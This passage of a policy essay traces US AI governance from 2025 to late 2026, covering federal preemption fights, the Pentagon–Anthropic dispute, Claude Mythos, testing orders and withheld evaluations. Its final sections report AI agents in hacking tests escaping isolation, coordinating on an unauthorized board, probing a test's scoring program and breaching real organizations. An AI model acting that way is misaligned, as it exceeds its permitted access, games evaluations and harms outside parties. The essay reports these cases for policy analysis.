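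The clause would also have cut off a source of evidence about AI danger. State legislators were writing the only American laws that would make frontier developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. New York's legislature passed such a bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and California enacted another, SB 53, in September. The clause would have prevented both states from enforcing these laws. It would have acted at an earlier stage than any of the five treatments, because companies would not have had to write the reports that officials might otherwise deny or withhold.

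Opposition came from both parties. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, defended a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the House bill, said she would have voted against it had she known about the clause. Seventeen Republican governors and forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in protest. Democrats such as Maria Cantwell argued that Congress would take protections away from consumers without replacing them. Amodei wrote in the New York Times that ten years was far too long for a technology that might change the world in two. He proposed a national rule requiring developers to disclose their safety tests.

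Cruz tried to save the clause by tying it to federal broadband money and then, in a deal with Blackburn, by shortening it to five years. Blackburn withdrew from the deal. On 1 July the Senate, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

The race argument lost badly, but evidence about frontier models played little part in its defeat. Amodei mentioned the blackmail test in his article, while most opponents talked about children, musicians and states' rights. Voters were familiar with these concerns, and each had supporters who could press their senators.

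### The Action Plan

On 23 July, three weeks after the Senate vote, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered in January. The plan begins by stating that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. *Noteworthy* (2025), a copy of the plan annotated by researchers at the think tank CNAS, includes a passage comparing this race to the space race.

Much of the plan follows from that opening. It calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, AGORA's database copy). It asks agencies to repeal rules that needlessly hinder AI and to review the investigations the Federal Trade Commission opened under Biden. It also revives part of the defeated clause by asking agencies to limit AI funding for states whose rules might make that funding less effective, but in the same passage it promises not to interfere with "prudent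 laws".

The AI Action Plan also accepted more evidence of danger than Lutnick had seven weeks earlier. It said that the inner workings of frontier systems were "poorly understood" and that developers often could not explain why a model gave a particular answer. It called for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to start a program on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), ways of controlling AI systems, and ways of making them resist attack. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger safeguards, praised these provisions but warned that the funding threat to states would divide both parties.

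| What the plan asks agencies to examine | Who does the work | What happens to the results |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions or censor answers | CAISI | Publish "as appropriate" |
| Whether frontier models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons | CAISI, with the developers and other agencies | No instruction to publish |
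| Whether adversaries' systems contain backdoors or show other malicious behavior | CAISI, with national security agencies | No instruction to publish |
| How AI affects employment and wages | Labor and Commerce departments | A new research hub produces regular analyses |

The AI Action Plan used the race as a reason to test American models. It said that because the United States led, the dangers in its best models were probably a preview of what adversaries would soon have. A government that believes this needs evidence of danger in order to compete. The reasoning works well for hacking and weapons. It also works for loss of control, but the plan, like Lutnick's statement, directs testers to look for malicious behavior only in adversaries' systems. The narrowing therefore continued in the tests, even as the research program on control began to reverse it.

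The request for regular analyses of AI's effect on jobs was a step forward from Vance's claim to his Paris audience that AI would not replace workers. The drafters wanted the government to prepare for a range of outcomes, though they did not predict mass unemployment.

The AI Action Plan's firmest rule would require every institution with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. The plan called for enforcement instead of voluntary promises. This was a serious response to a danger that Bengio's experts had described, but it put the burden on laboratories and DNA suppliers and did not delay AI developers. The plan has no binding requirement for developers, so, like Biden's record, it is weak evidence of what officials would do about a finding that called for delay.

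### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay about his fear of the systems his company was building. He wrote that its newest model showed growing signs that it was aware of its own situation. Sacks answered on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

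This is a clear case of discrediting, because Sacks answered Clark's claim about how a model behaves with a claim about Anthropic's motives for discussing it.

The charge deserves a hearing as a warning about legislation, as Vance's version of it did in Paris. The licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023 might have protected established companies. Looking at whom a bill burdens is one way to check for this. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei pointed out in reply that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, was aimed at developers with yearly revenue above $500 million and spared startups, which were also among Anthropic's most important customers. He added that the company had praised much of the Action Plan and preferred one national standard to many state ones.

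The reply answers the claim about startups well, but it does not show that Anthropic gains nothing from regulation, since a reputation for caution may attract customers. Sacks also had an interest, as a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in AI companies. Discounting the views of everyone with a stake in the matter would mean discounting his too, but not those of the independent scientists on Bengio's panel, to whom his charge did not apply.

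### The order of December 2025

In November Trump called for a single federal standard and wrote that China would otherwise "easily catch us" in the AI race. Republican leaders tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, and failed again. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* lists it as one of the four documents that define the administration's AI strategy.

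Because a president cannot cancel state laws by order, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States on the list could lose some of their federal broadband money. He justified these measures by citing a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. He also asked Sacks and another adviser to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI.

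Trump thus conceded the issue that had done most to defeat the clause in the Senate, but he made no similar exception for laws about catastrophic risk. He also told the Commerce Department to look for state laws whose disclosure requirements for developers might violate the First Amendment. If a court accepted that theory, it could strike down the reporting duties in laws like SB 53, and the public would lose the evidence of danger they produce. But he also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard, which, if strict, could produce more evidence than a few state laws. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act the following week.

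### Speed against "imperfect alignment"

The Pentagon made its own version of the race argument without Congress. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, secretary of the Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, signed a new strategy (Department of War, 2026). In it he told commanders to treat military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

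Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what its makers and users intend. Hegseth did not define the term, and his passage on responsible AI is mostly about removing "social ideology" from models, so he may have been thinking partly of political bias. If he meant alignment in the usual sense, his sentence is the plainest example of outweighing by a senior American official in this period.

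Hegseth's rule is a poor example of how to judge whether one risk outweighs another. Unlike the officials in the first section's worked example, Hegseth announced the result for every system in advance, without saying how badly aligned a model would have to be before commanders should wait. His rule comes close to what Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that any gain in speed is worth more than any reduction in risk.

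Other parts of the strategy affect how much new evidence commanders will get. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not fixed by statute, and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He also listed "test and evaluation and certification" in a sentence about eliminating blockers. He may have meant speeding up tests, but an officer in a hurry could read the ambiguous wording as permission to skip them.

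Hegseth's case is stronger than his critics allow. Armies have always fought with imperfect equipment, and a force that waits for a flawless system may lose to one that does not. He also asked for continuous field experiments with feedback in days instead of years, which should expose many faults faster than laboratory testing would. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the strategy for measuring success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability, which is slightly unfair because Hegseth also asked for measures of each system's effect on missions. But neither adoption rates nor average effects would reveal a system that works well a thousand times and then picks the wrong target.

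Less than six months earlier, the Action Plan had said that unpredictable models were hard to use in defense and concluded that the government should study them. Hegseth accepted the same point but told commanders to go ahead. In the strategy, he referred only to "adversaries" and never named China.

The Navy repeated his trade-off in its own strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. By June 2026, 1.5 million people a day were using the Pentagon's main AI platform, up from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025.

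### Anthropic's two limits

Hegseth's strategy also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. This led to a dispute with Anthropic, which had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

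The limit on surveillance rested on a view about civil liberties, but the limit on weapons rested partly on evidence of danger. On 26 February, Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. He allowed that they might one day be vital to national defense and offered to work with the department on making them more reliable, but the department had not accepted. His claim was an expert assessment without published measurements. But it went against his company's immediate financial interest, which is a reason to take it more seriously than most warnings from a seller.

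Amodei accepted much of the race argument. In the same statement he wrote that the United States had to use AI to defeat its autocratic adversaries, and that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

The Pentagon tried to discredit its critics and did not address whether Claude was reliable enough to choose targets safely. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, and that talk of such plans was "fake and being peddled by leftists in the media", according to Zeale's *Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* (2026). He gave Anthropic until the next afternoon to permit "all lawful purposes". Another official attacked Amodei personally, as the title of Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic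 CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026) shows.

The department had a serious argument about authority. In a democracy, elected leaders and the officers under them decide how to fight, and a contractor that can build refusals into a weapon's software has a kind of veto over those decisions. Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the department, and replied that it was free to choose another supplier.

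Amodei said officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rules, to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might sabotage American systems. Soon afterwards OpenAI agreed to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI cites similar limits but relies on contract terms and technical safeguards to enforce them. This suggests that the Pentagon objected less to the limits than to a company claiming the right to impose them.

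### The courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked both the designation and Trump's order on 26 March. She wrote that if the worry was about the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude". She called it an "Orwellian notion" that a company could be branded a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government, according to Fortune's *U.S. judge blocks Pentagon’s ‘Orwellian notion’ to label Anthropic a supply chain* (2026). She also found signs of "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Good Morning America's *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation for Anthropic* (2026). In August the court set the designation aside.

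The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in September, by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) attributes the difference to the statutes involved. The statute in the California case covers only sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the one in Washington covers "any person" who may "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks fits that description. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that only the company's actions mattered. They also concluded that the Pentagon had acted over the contract, not over the company's public warnings about AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now label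 any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing terms the government dislikes, even lawful terms applied in good faith.

Neither court decided, or had to decide, whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets. The rulings matter for evidence of danger because they affect other developers' incentives. A company that finds its model unfit for some task usually restricts the model. If it can lose all its defense work for doing so, it has a reason not to look for the problem, or not to mention it.

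In October 2026, seventeen former national security officials, including Sullivan, made a similar argument when they asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they said that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if the Pentagon could apply the label over any safeguard it disliked. They also used competition with China as an argument against the administration, warning that the government could lose access to advanced AI because of the ruling.

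The next month, a think tank aligned with Trump took the Pentagon's side, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats frontier models pose to the world (Foretek 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). As of 20 November, the full court had still not said whether it would rehear the case.

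## Claude Mythos and the withheld test reports, April–June 2026

On 7 April 2026, twelve days after Judge Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them.

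Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human guidance. Anthropic described three examples that programmers had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without catching the mistake. The third, a chain of flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine.

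A company that describes its own product as frighteningly capable is also advertising it. Outsiders had to take the figure of "thousands" on trust, but they could check the three examples, because the programs are open source and anyone can compare the old code with the corrected code. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, the British government's testers found the model better at hacking than earlier ones but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably on its own. Anthropic also gave up sales by limiting the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

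Anthropic made the race argument in the same announcement, calling the model's abilities "another reason" why the United States and its allies had to keep a decisive lead. It was asking officials to worry about AI as well as China.

### Why officials listened

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered the heads of large banks at the Treasury. They wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to defend their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News.

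The same government was then in court defending its label of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Officials could have cited that dispute and Anthropic's motives to discredit the evidence, yet Bessent acted on it at once. This evidence was easier to act on than earlier warnings. It concerned hacking, which Lutnick had named first among the "demonstrable" risks in 2025. The hacking threatened banks, which the Treasury already oversees. The remedy was to patch software, and the model that found the flaws could help, so nobody had to choose between acting on the finding and keeping the American lead.

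Officials soon discussed going further. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that the White House was considering making the Pentagon test any model that federal, state or local governments used. Hassett suggested testing new models as the Food and Drug Administration tests drugs, so that companies would release them only after they had been proved safe. Within hours Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote on X that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers", according to a Washington Post account relayed by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Hassett's idea, the kind of licensing that Altman had told the Senate would be disastrous, went no further.

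In April the White House asked the new director of CAISI, the testing office, to resign days after he started. He was a former Anthropic researcher, and some officials thought the feud with Anthropic was the cause, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. If they were right, part of the administration was pushing him out because he had worked at Anthropic while another part was acting on the company's evidence.

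### The announcement that disappeared

On 5 May CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, in addition to those from OpenAI and Anthropic (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Its testers would examine models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary. Developers often gave them versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which shows what a model can do for someone who has bypassed them. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan.

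Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) slightly overstated the shift when it called this a sharp change from the earlier approach of innovating without guardrails to beat China. CAISI had been testing models all along, and the Action Plan had asked for such tests. The new agreements extended the tests to most of the leading American developers at a time when officials had begun to care about the results.

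The page was gone by the afternoon of 11 May. Visitors saw an error message and later a redirect to CAISI's main site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Journal's sources said White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on the same subject. The Journal did not report that the agreements had ended, and CAISI continued testing. Removing the page hid the policy it described, but the page contained no findings about any model and so no evidence of danger.

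The executive order was late because officials disagreed about who should run the tests. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described a fight between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and people close to the industry. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the signing, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead.

### What the order contains

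A draft of the order gave the government 90 days to review a new model. Industry representatives argued that this would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, helped persuade Trump to hold the order back, according to Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis from a law institute that criticizes the administration. The same analysis says Sacks dropped his opposition when the review period was cut to 30 days. The draft would also have given CAISI a formal mandate, according to CCStartup's *White House internal fight stalls US AI regulation after Mythos* (2026), a weak source that credits the draft text to Axios.

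The reviewers therefore seem to have lost sixty days because of the race argument. The argument fits this measure badly, because reviewing finished models delays their release but not the work on the next ones. The company does lose sales during a delay, and American defenders wait longer for a tool they may need, but these harms have little to do with who gets ahead.

Trump signed the shorter version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He begins by promising not to stifle innovation with burdensome rules, then acknowledges that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations". He mentions adversaries who steal American intellectual property but names no rival country.

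The main provisions on new models are these:

- **Who reviews.** The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to build the system. The director of the NSA sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, and CAISI does not appear in the text.
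- **What they look for.** The threshold depends on "advanced cyber capabilities" alone.
- **How long they have.** Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Some summaries describe this as 30 days before public release, but the order sets no interval between the trusted partners and everybody else.
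- **Whether developers must take part.** They need not. Trump added that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or permission to release a model.
- **What is secret.** The testing process is classified. Agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the order contains no instruction to tell the public anything.

Other provisions deal with defense. Trump told agencies to protect their networks within 30 days and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can find flaws and distribute fixes. He singled out rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities for help. These are sensible responses to what Anthropic had reported, since small organizations are often slow to patch their software.

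Biden's order of 2023, which Trump had revoked, covered more dangers and placed firmer duties on developers.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | CAISI's agreements, May 2026 | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those of the companies that signed | Those above a cyber threshold set by the NSA director |
| Dangers | Cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, evasion of human control | Capabilities that bear on national security | Cyberattacks |
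| Developers' part | Had to report training, security and test results | Volunteer models for testing | Volunteer models for up to 30 days |
| Main government body | Commerce Department | CAISI, with other agencies | NSA, Treasury and the cybersecurity agency |

A company could still release a model over the government's objections. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to join, the threshold covered too few models, or the review was too short to find the risks. It also describes a continuing shift from safety, meaning giving AI human values, toward security against outside threats.

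Anthropic's system card for Mythos, a long report published with the model, included a wide assessment of the model's alignment as well as its hacking. Officials based a national policy on the hacking results and left the alignment results to the company. Three days after the order, Trump did require, in a separate memorandum, that AI systems adopted by the security agencies be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". That requirement covers more than hacking and is stricter than what Hegseth had told his commanders in January, but it applies to the systems the government uses, not to those companies release.

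### The ban on foreign users

On 12 June, within ten days of signing an order without mandatory controls, the administration imposed a mandatory control on Anthropic. The company had just released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its newer Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. According to the Brennan Center, the bureau apparently acted because another company had reported a loophole in the safeguards that foreign adversaries could use to look for flaws.

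Anthropic disabled the new model after a White House directive that Sy and Hudgins, in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, called unprecedented. The ban covered only foreigners, but a company that sells over the internet may have no quick way to identify them.

This was legally consistent with the order, but only barely. Trump's promise about licensing applies only to what "this section" authorizes, and the bureau relied on its existing power over exports. In practice, a developer could skip the voluntary review and still have its model switched off.

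The ban is the clearest counterexample so far to the claim that security framing makes governments ignore danger. Unlike Biden's officials, Trump's had a finding that gave them a reason to stop an American company, and they acted within days, even though this hurt a developer whose models they wanted to keep ahead of China's. But they could describe the danger as foreign. Export law covers foreigners and foreign countries, so it would not have helped against an American criminal using the same loophole, or against a model that caused harm without being asked to.

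The bureau's reasons are hard to judge because it gave them only vaguely. The Brennan Center noted suspicions, denied by the administration's allies, that the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic had played a part. Published test results might have settled the matter. Officials also disagreed among themselves. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not moved urgently enough.

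### The order to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Cairncross was the only official it named. Its anonymous sources said the halt would last while the government implemented the new executive order. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston did not deny the report. She told the Journal that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

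The executive order does not require the halt. It created a classified process for measuring how well models hack, but CAISI also examined biological risks and compared Chinese models with American ones. The order does not require CAISI to keep those results secret. The stated reason for the halt should also have lapsed by 1 August, when the agencies had to finish their work. They finalized the testing framework that month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), but ABC News found that CAISI, by then under a new name, was still publishing nothing in November. Officials either had other reasons from the start or found new ones.

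According to the Journal's sources, some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, and complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. On that account, the rivalry behind the halt was between offices in Washington, not with China. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, expressed doubt that Cairncross's office was really leading the response to Mythos. If it was not, the office would have had a motive to assert itself. Neither the officials' complaints nor the article proves what Cairncross intended.

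Sacks also worried that excessive testing, whoever ran it, could slow the release of models. Publishing a finished report does not cause such a delay, so competition with China explains the shorter review better than it explains the withheld reports.

Some accounts exaggerated what the public lost. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) claimed that CAISI had already published more than 40 evaluations. The number comes from the announcement that disappeared in May, but NIST wrote there that CAISI had "completed" more than 40, including some on models that companies had not yet released. CAISI had published only some of its work, including two reports on DeepSeek's models, in September 2025 and May 2026. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had never provided for public results, as the Congressional Research Service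 noted, so it had probably kept most of its findings on American models private even before it was told to stop publishing.

The halt was still a clear case of withholding. As a civilian agency, CAISI had until then been able to share its findings with the public and other researchers.

### The case for secrecy

A published test of a hacking tool can help hackers, so Anthropic withheld the details of flaws that nobody had repaired and published cryptographic hashes instead. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. Nobody can work back from the hash to the document, but changing one letter of the document would change the hash. When Anthropic later releases a description of a flaw, anyone can check that it matches the hash from April and that the company did not invent the flaw afterwards.

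Secrecy has other uses. A spy could use a report that ranks models by hacking skill to choose which one to steal. Developers hand CAISI their models with the safeguards removed, and might refuse if they expected the weaknesses to be made public. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues is also a reason to keep rivals from learning exactly how capable an AI model is.

These are good reasons to withhold particular facts, some of them only temporarily. Describing a flaw is much less dangerous once people have patched it. The danger in revealing that an unreleased model is good at hacking mostly ends when its developer announces it, as Anthropic did with Mythos before CAISI published anything. A summary that gives the kinds of test, the overall score and the limits of the method would teach an attacker little. Testers cannot always know which details will help an attacker, so a cautious official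 might delay even the summary. A general halt is harder to justify because it also covers tests of Chinese models that anyone can download and probe.

The companies being tested did not ask for the test reports to be withheld. The week before the Journal's report, OpenAI had called for CAISI to have more money and more responsibilities. OpenAI stood to benefit from this, because security agencies might delay a release that CAISI would only comment on. Still, its support suggests that CAISI's published work had not driven away the developers it depended on.

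### Senator Budd's letter

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on 26 June. Four days later his office released the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), under a headline about keeping America's "competitive edge".

In the letter, Budd (2026) cited the race with China as a reason for more openness. CAISI had publicly compared leading Chinese models with American ones and had published serious security flaws in DeepSeek's models, so that businesses could avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". He added that American companies and researchers learn from each other's published tests, and that CAISI's results would make them more competitive. He praised the NSA's expertise, accepted that adversaries might steal technology, and asked the officials to allow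 publication "to the extent possible".

The letter shows that a person can believe in the race with China and still want evidence published. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek were among the few official measurements of the American lead.

Budd's reasoning gives a stronger case for publishing some evidence than other evidence. A report that embarrasses DeepSeek directly helps the United States compete with China. A report that an American model deceives its users might help in the long run, by letting American developers fix the fault, but it would also give foreign customers a reason to buy elsewhere. An official who published only for the sake of the race could release the first report and withhold the second. Budd did not ask for the two to be treated differently, and his point about researchers applies to both, but he did not mention the public's interest in knowing what American models might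 do to them.

Budd's letter had produced no visible change by November.

### What outsiders can still check

Outsiders have more to work with than they had during the fallout tests of the 1950s. They can read developers' system cards, test any model they can buy, and study software flaws after they are fixed. Their findings can contradict a company's or an official's claims. These methods work poorly for the most capable models, which may be available only to a few trusted partners for weeks or longer. The scientists in St. Louis could measure strontium from the fallout in children's teeth, but outsiders have no copy of an unreleased model to test.

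Classified results also leave outsiders unable to judge the government. A company might release a new model after the NSA tests it and finds nothing alarming, or after the NSA finds that it can shut down a hospital's network and officials decide that speed matters more. The public would see the same release in both cases and couldn't tell whether officials had weighed the danger, ignored it or never found it. It also couldn't learn from a mistake until the harm occurred. Nor can outsiders see whether the threshold is so high that no model reaches it.

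By September, the White House had not released even its testing framework. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. Cairncross's office then declined to hand over the main ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A framework describes procedures, so most of it should be less useful to an attacker than a test result.

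In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which cites Politico. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems first. The institute still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

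Outsiders could review the tests without the government publishing anything sensitive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The governing text clearly has him set the standard and is vaguer about who applies it, but either way no outsider checks the result. The article proposes that research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have security clearances and take no money from AI developers, assess the tests before the agencies decide. They could catch a badly designed test or an unreasonable threshold.

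These centers work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. They would be as bound by secrecy as the agencies, so they could not warn the public if officials overruled them. Legislators with clearances could hear from them, but the order does not require the agencies to report to Congress.

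## The call to slow down and Trump's answer, July–December 2026

While officials in Washington argued about who should test new AI models, agents taking such a test attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI concluded that the attackers were probably its own agents, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

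### The July incidents

OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test and meant them to work in isolation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

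The attack on Hugging Face is closer to one event than to 700, because agents that read one another's messages influence one another. The 700 out of 1,200 is therefore not the rate at which OpenAI's agents misbehave. The attack is still better evidence of AI danger than Anthropic's blackmail test of 2025, which took place in an invented scenario. Nobody planned the attack, and no criminal or foreign spy directed it, so it is the kind of danger that Lutnick had left off CAISI's list.

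On 30 July Anthropic said that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during hacking tests that the company had set up wrongly, the earliest in April. One of the models, Mythos 5, had put a malicious package on PyPI, a public software library, and the package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations* (2026). In September the company disclosed a fourth incident. By November, OpenAI's agents had also hacked into an Australian government portal, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), and other laboratories had reported similar cases.

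When a company tells a model to hack and connects it to the wrong network, the fault is partly human, and the company can fix that kind of mistake more easily than it can fix a model that picks its own targets. But a company's mistakes can also produce such a model. Amodei attributed Anthropic's incidents partly to broken training environments that the company had failed to filter out, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

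### Amodei's plan

Amodei gave two reasons for the essay he published on 12 September. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which he granted had hurt nobody and done little economic damage. But his forecast of an internet takeover within six to twelve months was about a more capable swarm with the same faults, which he thought could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

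This forecast assumes agents will become more capable while their behavior stays as bad as it was in July. If developers can fix the behavior first, the forecast will be wrong, which is why Amodei wants more time. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Researchers can now study real misbehavior, and he believes an extra year or two of this work before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk. He called the goal "pacing the frontier", which is also the title of an open letter he pointed readers to.

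His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Anthropic promised to admit them whatever its rivals did. They would have desks, badges and company computers, and they could publish their conclusions. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings just because they were unfavorable, Infobae reports. The government had also tested Anthropic, but it kept its own test reports from the public.

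Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so the American government would have to grant them an exemption. In the last step, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks a speed limit on self-improving AI is just barely possible, and he compares it to the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

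According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei holds that a deal with China needs either strong verification or terms so narrow that cheating would bring no decisive military advantage. Cold War treaties support him on both points. Each side could detect violations of the test ban from outside, and Soviet cheating on the germ-weapons treaty brought no known military advantage. A general limit on the speed of AI development would meet neither condition, and Amodei says it would be much harder to achieve because the reward for cheating could be enormous.

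### The condition about China

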